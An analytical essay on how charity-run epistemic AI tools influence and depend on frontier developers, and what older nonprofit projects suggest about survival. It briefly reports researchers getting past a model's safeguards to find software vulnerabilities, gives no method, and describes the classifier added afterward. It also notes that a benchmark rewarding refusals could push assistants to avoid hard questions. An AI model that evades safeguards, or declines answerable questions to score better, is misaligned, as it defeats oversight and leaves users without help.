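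A successful design can do harm when another company adopts it. Yoel Roth, who used to run trust and safety at Twitter, has said that Birdwatch, which became Community Notes, was meant to complement the company's own curation team and never to replace it. Bridging is a good way to choose between proposed notes, but it doesn't investigate claims or fund people who do. If Meta would have kept paying American fact-checkers had Community Notes not existed, the loss of their work should count as a harm of the design. But Meta may have wanted to drop them anyway, in which case having a replacement ready probably made things better.

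X is now piloting another use of the idea, labeling some ordinary opinions as "liked by people from different perspectives." These labels are closer to what Polis does than Community Notes is. But they are an obvious next step for a team that already has the algorithm, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

### Polis at the AI companies

There is better evidence that Polis reached frontier developers, because they used the software itself. In 2023 Anthropic explored using Polis to decide how a model should behave. Tang mentioned this work while discussing vTaiwan with Yasmin Green, the head of Google's Jigsaw unit, saying that a publication with Anthropic had come out that day and that people had used Polis for it.

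Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, advised OpenAI in 2023 on how very large groups could deliberate more efficiently. He also helped award $1 million in grants to teams working on the problem. Polis still needed a lot of human work to screen statements and interpret the results, and language models seemed likely to help with both. The people who run a charity's product know exactly which steps are slow, so its faults can be part of what makes it useful to a large company.

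In both cases, a developer was interested enough to spend money or staff time. This doesn't show that the models people use today behave differently as a result, because a company can run an experiment, publish it, and go back to its usual methods.

The conversation with Jigsaw is even weaker evidence. Green already knew about vTaiwan, and when Tang told her about the Anthropic work, she said she would write it down. Such a note may well be the first step towards adoption, but most presumably lead nowhere. If Jigsaw later built similar software, the conversation would show only that it knew about Polis. Reused code or an acknowledgement from Jigsaw would be much stronger evidence.

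### Benchmarks as a way in

A company can adopt a benchmark more easily than a design, because it can keep its own product and methods and only has to care about the score. Finnveden thinks good benchmarks can last longer than most improvements to AI systems, because people may keep working to beat them for years. Forethought suggests that tests of honesty could help developers build highly honest systems.

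If a test showed that one company's assistant invents 8% of its citations and another's invents 2%, the first company's engineers would have a target and its customers would have a reason to complain. Without the test, both groups might be unaware of the problem.

Developers do respond to outside tests in other areas. For example, OpenAI published its own analysis of its low score on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark clearly prompted the work. But OpenAI changed only how it ran the test, not the model, and the benchmark consists of puzzle games, which have little to do with honesty.

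A developer's dated statement that it changed how it trains a model because of a truthfulness benchmark's results would be much better evidence of the benchmark's influence than a published score. Full Fact could ask the companies it scores for such statements and compare models released before and after each round. Improvement on questions the companies have never seen would be more convincing than improvement on the published ones.

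A popular benchmark can also spread a mistake. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 20 correctly and declines the rest. A test that counts only false statements ranks the second model higher. If several companies trained for that score, millions of people would get assistants that avoid hard questions. A small project that designs such a test influences many people beyond its own users, whether the effect is good or bad.

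### People

Finnveden mentions skills among the things that can survive a failed project. Someone who spends two years learning why a model makes bad forecasts may improve the next model faster than a newcomer would. He thinks working inside a frontier company has a further advantage, because staff can plan around new models and try prototypes before release.

Birdwatch is a well-documented example of outside expertise entering a company. Emily Thai came to the team from a social-impact incubator at the University of Chicago and worked as an embedded consultant. She helped run an advisory board of academics who studied misinformation and online communities. She says such advisers could tell the team, for instance, that a community like Wikipedia should start small and establish its norms before growing. The pilot started with 500 people, at a company that usually tried new features on at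 least a million or so. Lucas Neumann, the product's designer, credits Thai with a lot of work on the form that raters fill in, which determines what data the algorithm gets.

The team had fewer than ten people at the time, so one person with the right knowledge could matter a great deal, whereas the same advice might have been ignored in a department of 500. People who join a company can also leave, and public-interest organizations can benefit from what they learned there. By 2024 Thai was working at a charity evaluator, and said that her experience with Community Notes affected how she thought about finding the truth in that job.

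A funder shouldn't count every researcher's move to a large company as a success. If an AI developer hires a charity's best researcher, the gain is what she changes there beyond what the next candidate would have changed, minus whatever the charity can no longer do. She might make the answers millions of people get slightly more accurate, or she might spend her time on a coding product because her manager needs that. Her job title won't show which happened, so a funder would have to ask her a year or two later what she had worked on and what the company would have done without her.

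### How much credit to give

Influence on a large company can be valuable even when it is unlikely. Suppose a published design has a 10% chance of bringing a feature forward by three months, and the feature saves each of 10 million users one minute a month. The expected benefit is

0.1 × 3 months × 10,000,000 minutes a month ÷ 60 = 50,000 hours

which is over a third of the 138,000 hours that the invented research tool saved its own users. If the chance is 1%, the figure falls to 5,000 hours. Everything depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and a founder's recollection of having inspired somebody is poor evidence for it.

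A project can collect better evidence of its influence if it starts early. It can publish its designs with dates, keep a record of which companies asked about them, and release its code under a licence that lets companies reuse it openly. When a company launches something similar, the project can ask the engineers what they had read and what they would have built otherwise. Some won't answer, and those who do may give the project too much credit or forget what they read. But a few frank answers soon after the launch would be better evidence than the arguments about Polis, which began after the algorithm was running.

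## Dependence on frontier developers' models

A charity that hopes to influence a frontier developer is often also its customer, because most epistemic tools run on models rented from such developers. A developer that might copy a tool's best feature can also raise the price of the model the tool uses, replace that model, or stop supplying it.

### What a small tool buys

Developers charge for API use by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. Suppose the charity's claim checker handles 10,000 claims a month. For each one, the model reads 20,000 tokens of articles and official figures and writes 1,000. With prices per million tokens,

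monthly bill = 200 × input price + 10 × output price

If the checker runs on GPT-5 mini, it depends on a model that OpenAI is withdrawing in December 2026. The prices below come from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

| Model | Input / output price | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $70 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends | $1.00 / $5.00 | $250 |
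| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | $0.10 / $0.50 | $25 |

The bill more than triples if the charity needs Terra, and falls by almost two-thirds if Luna checks claims well enough. Both changes are small compared with one salary. But if the checker became popular and handled ten million claims a month, moving to Terra would add $180,000 a month, and users of a free tool bring in no money to cover it.

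This money buys the charity answers, but no copy of the model and no right to keep using it. The charity also gets improvements it didn't have to develop. Metaculus' simple forecasting bots, for example, gained about 0.9 points a month this way. But the charity's rivals and the general assistants get the same improvements, so its users benefit but its advantage doesn't grow.

Some small projects pay less than full price for model access. FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, for instance, provide part of their truth-seeking funding as computing credits. Credits can pay for a prototype that nobody would otherwise have built. But if the credits work with only one supplier, the project will probably design its tool around that supplier's models, and it will face substantial bills once it has users.

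### When a supplier retires or changes a model

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It promises at least three months for specialised versions, including its deep research models, but can retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists two preview models with built-in search among those due to shut down on 23 July 2026. A fact-checking tool that relied on one of them for web searches would have needed another way to find evidence.

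Even the ordinary models are soon retired. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to remove it from the API on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and tentatively scheduled its retirement for 14 months later, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A three-year project will therefore probably have to change its main model at least twice.

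Replacing a retired OpenAI model can be as simple as editing one line of code, but until somebody edits it, every request to the old model returns an error. Some settings also differ between models. For instance, GPT-5 had a "minimal" reasoning setting that its replacements lack.

A project loses more if it has fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on the project's own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they are based on, and it is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Suppose a charity had trained GPT-4.1 mini on 5,000 of its own fact-checks. From 6 January 2027 it could no longer train a replacement with OpenAI, and on 14 January its trained model would stop working. It would still have the fact-checks, which it could use with another supplier or an open-weight model.

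Retiring a model also makes research harder to repeat. OpenAI will remove o3, which Lu tested as a forecaster, from its API on the same day as GPT-5. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a university team is unlikely to pay for that to check one paper. Six months' notice could also be too short to finish a year-long trial of an epistemic tool on the model it started with.

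An error message at least shows people that something is wrong. As of 13 November, Google instead planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026. TecAdmin points out that software would keep working while its answers, speed and cost changed. This is more convenient than an error for most programs, but a fact-checking tool might start calling 12% of true claims false instead of 6%, with nothing on the screen to alert its users.

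### When access stops

On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers. SpaceX already owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI kept its existing models available for the longest notice period in the contract, but said it would not provide future ones.

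Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that he had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure." International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also quotes him saying that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had an interest in reassuring customers, but if the figure is right, most of the product would have worked as before.

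The shutoff did not happen. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) says the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

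Even after a shutoff, Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, though *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that this would not restore every feature. Programmers can manage this, but a charity that asked journalists to open an OpenAI account and enter an API key would probably lose many of them.

It is hard to say how much this case should worry a small project. A charity with 10,000 users has far less bargaining power than a company worth $60 billion, so it probably couldn't win an extension. But OpenAI acted because it distrusted the new owner, and it has little reason to distrust a charity that makes a claim checker. The risk seems greater for a startup that might be sold. If Google bought a research assistant that ran partly on Claude and GPT models, Anthropic and OpenAI might reconsider supplying it.

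A government can also force a willing developer to cut off access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had to "abruptly disable" the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

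Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The damage to small projects was probably slight, because Anthropic's other models kept working and few tools can have depended on a three-day-old model. The damage would have been worse if the order had come six months after the release. A British charity such as Full Fact would also have fared worse than an American one, because the order would have excluded its staff even if Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality.

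None of these companies is a nonprofit that makes epistemic tools. Full Fact lost funding when Google changed its plans, but it did not lose access to a model. A supplier could plausibly harm small projects in this field by refusing them access to its models, but there is little evidence so far that this has happened.

### Rules and restricted models

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic argued that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude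 Opus 4.8.

A tool for researching AI risk could run into such rules more often than one for researching nutrition, because its users will ask about cyberattacks and other dangerous subjects. If a policy analyst asks whether a reported attack on a power grid was technically possible, part of the answer might come from Fable 5 and part from Opus 4.8. Unless the tool records which model answered each request, its developers could mistake the older model's errors for the newer one's.

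Suppliers also restrict how customers can use their models' answers. OpenAI says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which are similar to xAI's own, in a case involving training models on OpenAI's data. A charity that plans to train a cheap claim checker on a frontier model's answers should read the supplier's terms first.

Some customers get models that others can't use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a similar arrangement from 7 August, with two levels of access for approved defenders.

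So far these restrictions have probably limited epistemic tools very little. Someone reviewing studies of creatine doesn't need a model that can attack software, and Fable 5 gives her most of that model's other abilities. The effect would be much larger if developers kept their best research or forecasting models inside the company for a few months.

Cursor apparently went without Astra from September until December because OpenAI, which was selling a competing coding product, had refused it future models. In forecasting, a similar three-month delay would set an outside tool back 2.7 points, at the 0.9 points a month that Metaculus measured. A scaffold that added 8 points to the same model would lead the supplier's own product by only 5.3, while one that added 2 would be behind it, and its users would do better to go straight to the supplier.

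### When the supplier competes

Economists have studied similar conflicts on other platforms where the owner sells products alongside outside businesses. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) collected data on a large set of products that independent sellers offered on Amazon, and later checked whether Amazon had begun selling them too.

Amazon had entered 3% of these markets after ten months. At that rate, it would enter about 17% in five years. It was more likely to choose products with high sales and good reviews, and less likely to choose products that took a lot of effort to sell, such as those that customers ask many questions about.

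Zhu and Liu estimated the effects by matching products that Amazon had started selling itself with similar products that it had not. Amazon's entry increased demand for the products and reduced shipping costs for customers, but independent sellers became less inclined to expand on the platform. This is bad for the sellers, but a charity should also care about the customers. If OpenAI launches a free claim checker that works as well as the charity's and reaches a hundred times as many people, the public is better informed even though the charity has lost its reason to continue.

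Zhu and Liu describe earlier case studies in which Intel, by contrast, tried not to compete with companies whose devices relied on its chips, because those companies had to invest heavily before they could sell anything. Intel sometimes entered a market when it was dissatisfied with their products and wanted competition to make them innovate. Intel's aim is weaker evidence that its entry increased innovation than a measured rise would be.

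Results from other platforms vary. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 2,300 groups of similar products on JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Independent sellers' prices and revenue rose when the retailer competed with them, perhaps because its presence made the products more visible. But JD.com entered only 18 of the groups during the month studied, too few to show that its entry caused the increases. Zhu's survey of the research, *Friends or foes?*, finds that platform owners enter their partners' markets for several reasons, with mixed effects on those partners.

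The JD.com study explains its result with a model in which the retailer stays out of a market if entering would drive the sellers away, because it would lose their fees. A frontier developer has less reason to stay out. If a research assistant's users move to ChatGPT, OpenAI loses the assistant's API payments but may gain their subscriptions. A general model may also learn to check claims, and so compete with the assistant, without anyone at the company deciding to enter that market.

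Zhu and Liu advise sellers to combine many less popular products, to choose products that take effort to sell, and to keep finding new ones. The second seems most useful for epistemic AI. A tool that needs months of work with one country's health ministry is a less attractive target than a chat window that summarises papers, but it also costs the charity more and will reach fewer people.

### Ways to depend less on one supplier

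The simplest defence is to make the tool work with several companies' models, as Elicit does. If one supplier raises its price or cuts off access, the project can use another. When the order against Fable 5 arrived, a team that had already tested its prompts on another model could have switched the same evening.

Switching to another supplier's model takes more work than changing one line of code. Each model may need different prompts and settings, and the project has to test every combination it wants to support. It may also have to give up features that only one supplier offers, such as the OpenAI memory features that helped Astra so much on ARC-AGI-3. A small team could reasonably build for one supplier and keep a simpler version ready for a second.

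A second American supplier won't help if a government order covers both. An open-weight model gives better protection, because nobody can retire a copy that the charity has already downloaded. The charity then has to run the model on its own computers or pay a hosting company, and accept somewhat worse answers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. At 0.9 points a month, a forecasting tool would lose about 3.6 points, less than the best custom scaffolds added in Metaculus' tournament. The lag may be longer in other kinds of work, and a downloaded model falls further behind until the charity replaces it.

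A model's country of origin can also matter. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor has since told two US congressional committees that it would consider phasing out Chinese models. The committees' report proposes banning such models from federal computer systems and contracts, and says the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance. If Congress adopts the ban, a charity that built its tool on a Chinese model couldn't sell it to the American officials whose decisions it hopes to improve.

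Every project needs a fixed set of tests to run before each change, whichever model it uses. OpenAI also recommends this and suggests comparing answers, speed and cost. A claim-checking project could keep 500 real claims that people have carefully checked, run the old and new models on them, and count the claims that only one model got right. If only the old model is right on 27 claims and only the new one is right on 13, the new model is probably worse, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25. With 100 claims, the same rates would give about 5 and 3, a difference that could easily be luck.

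The tests should also include the cases that matter most to users, such as claims in less common languages, because the average score can improve while results on those cases get worse. Most of the cost is paying people to check the claims, and the set needs new claims from time to time because later models may have been trained on the old ones. A project should keep its tests in its own files. OpenAI used to offer a service for running such tests, but made it read-only and scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026.

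### Judging the company that supplies the model

A tool that assesses AI companies has a further problem if one of them supplies its model. For example, a website that tracks whether frontier developers keep their safety promises might use Claude to read Anthropic's documents and decide whether Anthropic kept its own. Even if every verdict is fair, readers will reasonably ask whether Claude is more lenient toward the company that trained it.

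The website could test for this bias by swapping the company names in 200 promises and checking whether the verdicts change. If Claude marks broken promises as kept more often when they are attributed to Anthropic, the bias is real and the site can report its size. The test works less well for famous events, because the model may recognise the company from the details.

Using a competitor's model only partly solves the problem, since OpenAI gains if Anthropic looks bad. A better arrangement would use one model from each of two rival companies and one open-weight model, and have a person decide whenever they disagree. People should also check a random sample of the cases where all three agree, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. If the models disagree on a tenth of 2,000 promises, people would need to read those 200 plus the sample, which a small team could manage.

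A project that depends on Anthropic for free credits and model access may hesitate to publish a harsh report on the company, even if nobody there would object. It can reduce this pressure by paying the normal price for any model it evaluates and by publishing its data and prompts, so that others could continue the work if it lost access.

Some assessments still require the company's cooperation. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model. An outside group can't check that without access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic and the American government decide who gets it. Anyone running a benchmark also has to send the questions to the company being tested, which could then train later models on them. Full Fact will face this problem with its benchmark of assistants, and could reduce it by holding back some questions for each new round.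 It could avoid the problem completely only by testing open-weight models on its own machines.

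## Nonprofit and open projects that lasted beside commercial products

Wikipedia, Let's Encrypt, Signal and Firefox are tempting models for epistemic AI because they have all lasted at least ten years beside products from much richer companies. They survived in quite different ways, so for each one it helps to know what the commercial rival offered, what the project had that the rival couldn't easily copy, who funded the project, and what would probably have happened without it.

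### Wikipedia

Microsoft began selling Encarta, an encyclopedia with paid writers and editors, in 1993 and closed it in 2009. Google opened Knol, where named authors could share the advertising income from their articles, in 2008 and closed it in 2012. Either company could have paid an expert to write a better article than Wikipedia's on any one subject, but hiring enough people to correct articles on every subject within hours of the news changing would have been much harder. Wikipedia had unpaid volunteers who did that. It still has no advertising and relies on public donations (Pew Research Center, 2026).

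Without Wikipedia there would probably still be a large free encyclopedia, but a company might own it. China has blocked Wikipedia since 2019, and people there can use Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the search company Baidu. Its users write the articles, so volunteers will evidently work for a company too. But Baidu has to follow Chinese censorship rules, and it was able to copy an idea that Wikipedia had already shown to work.

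AI assistants and search summaries now compete with Wikipedia by using its text to answer questions that people used to visit the site to ask. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that attributes part of the decline to Google's AI summaries. According to the paper, the summaries reduced visits from search engines by about 5%, although Google disputes the measure. If two-thirds of Wikipedia's readers come from search, that would reduce total readership by a little over 3%, so the summaries may not be the main cause of the decline.

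More recent figures are less precise. Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), published in November, confirms that human readership is falling, mainly because fewer people arrive from search engines. The size of the decline is unclear because the foundation has changed how it identifies automated visits. Bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center.

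The number of active editors is also falling, and Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports especially steep drops in new accounts. Losing editors could matter more than losing page views, because someone who reads a fact in a chatbot's answer never sees the edit button. If the volunteers leave, the assistants will lose one of their best sources, as Grok would if Factnameh closed.

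Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (January 2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as paying customers, alongside Google, which had signed in 2022. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* notes that the announcement left out the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the deals make up for lost donations. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text for free, which limits what Wikimedia Enterprise can charge. The companies are mostly paying for fast, reliable access to the data.

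Falling traffic is bad for Wikipedia's survival but a poor measure of its impact. A person who gets a correct date from an AI assistant that learned it from Wikipedia benefits as much as someone who looks it up on the site.

### Let's Encrypt

When a web address starts with "https", the connection is encrypted, so the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can't read or alter the data sent over it. To offer this, a website needs a certificate, a signed file showing that the server belongs to that address. Companies called certificate authorities sell them. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) put the average price from the five largest at $178 a year in 2015. Installing a certificate often took more than an hour, and the website's owner had to do it again whenever the certificate expired.

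Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates automatically since December 2015. A program on the website's server requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, which the program puts in a file on the site. If Let's Encrypt can fetch that file, the requester must control the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. Certificates normally last 90 days, and the program repeats the process before they expire.

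A company that earned $178 from each certificate had little reason to copy this. One authority, StartCom, already gave free certificates to noncommercial sites, but it charged to cancel them, which caused problems when a serious security bug forced many sites to cancel theirs.

Technology companies paid most of Let's Encrypt's costs. It spent about $3 million in 2018, and Aas and colleagues report that 83% of its funding came from corporate sponsors. It also needed IdenTrust, a commercial certificate authority that browsers already trusted, to vouch for it. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust, and a new one can wait years to be trusted on older phones. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, says it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust's help.

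ISRG judges its impact mainly by the share of page loads that are encrypted. In its annual report, ISRG (2025) says the share was 39% when the organization started, though its anniversary post says "below 30%". Changelog's *Let's Encrypt* quotes 58% for June 2017 and 81% for early 2020. The share has stayed at around 80% since then.

Let's Encrypt's own certificates can explain only a small part of the rise in encrypted page loads. In January 2019 they were on 58% of the active encrypted addresses that Aas and colleagues counted, but they protected only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by people using Firefox's test version. Most of those addresses belonged to small sites with few visitors. If about 80% of page loads were encrypted by then, Let's Encrypt's certificates covered roughly 3% of all page loads, while the encrypted share had risen by about 40 percentage points.

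Some of the 3% also replaced certificates that sites had been buying. Aas and colleagues looked at 94,000 long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt and found that 75% had previously used another authority. At $178 each, the sites that switched would have saved a total of $12.5 million a year, four times what Let's Encrypt spent. But most of that money simply moved from certificate companies to website owners, without making anyone's connection safer. Across all the sites that adopted Let's Encrypt, though, most were new to encryption.

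The indirect effect may be larger. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, which pushed site owners to encrypt. Those warnings would have been much harder to justify if even small sites had needed to spend $178 and an afternoon on encryption. But Google and others were pressing for encryption anyway, and from 2014 Cloudflare offered it free to sites that used its network.

The share of encrypted page loads rose by about 10 points a year. If the whole rise would have happened six months later without Let's Encrypt, then at any time during those years, about 5% of page loads were encrypted because of it. ISRG says in the annual report that it "can't claim all the credit", which seems right.

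### Signal

Signal is a free messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation can read the messages, not the company that carries them. People's friends were already on WhatsApp, an advantage Signal could not match. But Signal's team had an unusually good encryption method, the Signal Protocol, and had published how it worked.

WhatsApp adopted Signal's protocol and finished rolling it out to more than a billion people in April 2016. Both organisations announced the work, so Signal's influence is much better documented than any influence Polis had on Community Notes. Even if Signal's help brought encryption to WhatsApp only one month sooner, it added about a billion user-months of private messaging, which an app with 40 million users would take more than two years to provide.

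WhatsApp might have added end-to-end encryption without Signal, as Apple had done with iMessage in 2011. But secure protocols are difficult to design, and a hurried one could have had flaws that nobody noticed for years.

Signal's early grants included money from the Open Technology Fund, which the American government finances. In 2018 Brian Acton, a WhatsApp co-founder who had left the company, provided $50 million to set up the Signal Foundation. In 2023 Signal said it expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, so Acton's money would cover about one year at that rate.

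WhatsApp's messages would presumably have stayed encrypted even if the Signal app had closed in 2017. Signal has added less since then than before, though it keeps almost no record of who talks to whom and gives people an alternative if WhatsApp changes its policies.

### Firefox and Fakespot

Firefox had its greatest effect early. When Mozilla, a nonprofit, released version 1.0 in November 2004, most people used Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had hardly changed for three years. Firefox had tabs, blocked pop-up advertisements and let users add features. Microsoft announced a new version of Internet Explorer three months later. The timing doesn't prove that Firefox was the reason, but Microsoft faced little competition from other browsers.

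Firefox peaked at about 30% of the browser market around 2010. It now has between 2% and 3%, mostly because people moved to Google's Chrome. Google also funded Firefox during most of that decline. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of this comes from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Google therefore supplies roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

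Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox because it earns money when Firefox users search. Yahoo bought that position in the United States for three years from late 2014, but few companies today could pay as much as Google does. Although Mozilla is a nonprofit that exists partly to limit the power of large technology companies, it argued against a ban on such payments in the American government's antitrust case over Google's search business. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue.

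Mozilla also owned Fakespot, probably the closest of these examples to an epistemic AI tool. Fakespot used AI to estimate whether online product reviews were genuine. It was an independent startup until Mozilla bought it in 2023 and built it into Firefox as Review Checker. Mozilla shut down the whole service on 1 July 2025.

Mozilla's *Investing in what moves the internet forward* (2025) explains only briefly that the idea "resonated" but "didn't fit a model we could sustain." OMG! Ubuntu's *Mozilla kills Pocket so it can focus on Firefox* (2025) calls Fakespot obscure and says Mozilla did little with it. That seems slightly unfair given Review Checker, but a feature in a browser with under 3% of the market could not reach most shoppers.

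Money was a problem for Fakespot because shoppers rarely pay for advice about reviews, and a shop that profits from good reviews has little reason to pay a service that questions them. The shops also had better evidence. Amazon, for example, can see which accounts bought a product and when, while Fakespot mostly had to work from what was on the page. Fakespot also relied on other companies to reach people, and in 2021 Apple removed Fakespot's iPhone app after Amazon complained.

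Mozilla's announcement includes no user numbers or costs, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these problems contributed to Fakespot's closure, or whether general assistants also played a part. People can now paste a page of reviews into a chatbot and ask which look fake, but nobody seems to have tested whether the answers are as good as Fakespot's.

Mozilla began its post announcing the closure by calling Firefox "the only major browser not backed by a billionaire." It was cutting other products to concentrate on Firefox, which funds nearly all its work. A larger nonprofit can therefore rescue a small tool for a while, but the tool still has to compete with the nonprofit's other work.

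### How they stayed alive

Wikipedia relies most on volunteers. They make a project cheap to run, and a company can't simply hire them away, because many would stop enjoying the work if it became a job. But people have to discover the project before they can volunteer, so fewer visitors eventually means fewer volunteers. A product that gives readers the same information elsewhere can therefore hurt Wikipedia even if it isn't meant to replace it.

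Let's Encrypt and Signal each created a method that others could adopt. Let's Encrypt's procedure for requesting certificates is now an open standard that several commercial authorities support. This protects the benefit more than the organisation. If Let's Encrypt closed, most of its websites could switch to another authority with the same software, although some might have to pay. Let's Encrypt now serves 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier, but it may matter less to each of them than it did in 2016 because the alternatives have improved. ISRG also worries that people will take a service they never notice for granted and stop supporting it.

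Trust in an organisation without a profit motive is harder to measure. Let's Encrypt's founders chose a nonprofit partly because it has no owners who could sell it or change its purpose. In 2025 Let's Encrypt became the first major certificate authority to switch off an old system through which browsers revealed which sites people were visiting. A company could have done the same, but would have had less reason to go first. Nonprofits can still lose trust. The Wikimedia Foundation says that trust in Wikipedia and awareness of it both fell in the first half of 2025.

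Money from a rival has kept Firefox going. Such funding can last for decades if the rival gets something in return, but the project then has to keep providing it. Money from the rival's competitors may be safer. OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers began in 2004, competes with Google Maps. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all use its data and have paid staff to improve it, because they would otherwise have to buy maps from another company or make their own. If one of them loses interest, the others still have a reason to continue.

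Most of these projects combine several kinds of support. Let's Encrypt had corporate sponsors, an open standard, and volunteers who answered questions on its forum. It is hard to say which of these was essential, because we can't observe how the project would have done without each one.

### The projects that people forget

People choose the four famous projects as examples because they lasted, so the four are a poor sample for working out what makes a project last.

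To learn anything from the nonprofit software projects that survived, a funder has to know how many failed projects did the same things. Suppose that 200 projects start, four become famous, and all four gave their product away. If 190 of the 196 failures also gave theirs away, only about 2% of the projects with a free product succeeded, and the four successes are little evidence that giving a product away helps.

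Early online encyclopedias are one of the few groups of projects in which someone has studied the failures as well as the successes. The researcher Benjamin Mako Hill compared Wikipedia with seven other attempts, none of which attracted nearly as many contributors. One of them was Nupedia, an earlier project by Wikipedia's founders. Experts wrote its articles and took them through several rounds of review, and it finished only about two dozen. When Wikipedia started in January 2001, someone choosing between the two would have had good reason to prefer Nupedia because it had experts.

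Ordinary fact-checking projects give a better idea of the odds of survival than Wikipedia does. Roughly 6.5% of them closed in 2025, according to the 2026 census. At that rate, about half would close within ten years. AI tools may close faster, since a fact-checking project mostly has to keep paying its staff, while an AI tool also has to keep up with new models. The census also probably misses projects that closed before anyone noticed them.

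However, a project that closes may still have succeeded. Signal would still have been one of the most successful privacy projects ever if it had closed after WhatsApp adopted its protocol. Firefox has survived for more than 20 years but probably changed its rivals most in its first five.

### Why AI tools are different

Running costs are the most obvious difference. In 2017 Let's Encrypt served about 46 million websites on a budget of $2.61 million, or less than 6 cents per website for the year. The hypothetical claim checker would pay about 2.5 cents per claim with GPT-6.1 Terra, so checking three claims would cost more than Let's Encrypt spent on a website in a year. With the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, it could check about 23 claims for that amount.

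Those prices will probably keep falling, but each new question to an AI tool will still cost money. Wikipedia spends very little when one more person reads an article, because a volunteer has already written it. A free AI tool that suddenly became popular could run out of money, while a surge of readers would bring Wikipedia more donors. Even Signal, which doesn't have to generate the messages it delivers, expected to need $50 million a year to deliver them.

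Speed of change is probably more important. A good Wikipedia article about the French Revolution can stay useful for many years with small corrections, and a certificate does much the same job today as in 2016. Even Firefox declined slowly compared with AI tools. Its market share fell from about 30% to about 2.5% in 15 years, halving about every four years, while the benefit that some programming scaffolds added to new models halved in two to six months. Market share and added benefit are different measures, and users often stay with a product after it stops being the best. But the slow decline gave Mozilla time to raise money and try new ideas, while a charity with a fading AI tool may have only one or two grant cycles.

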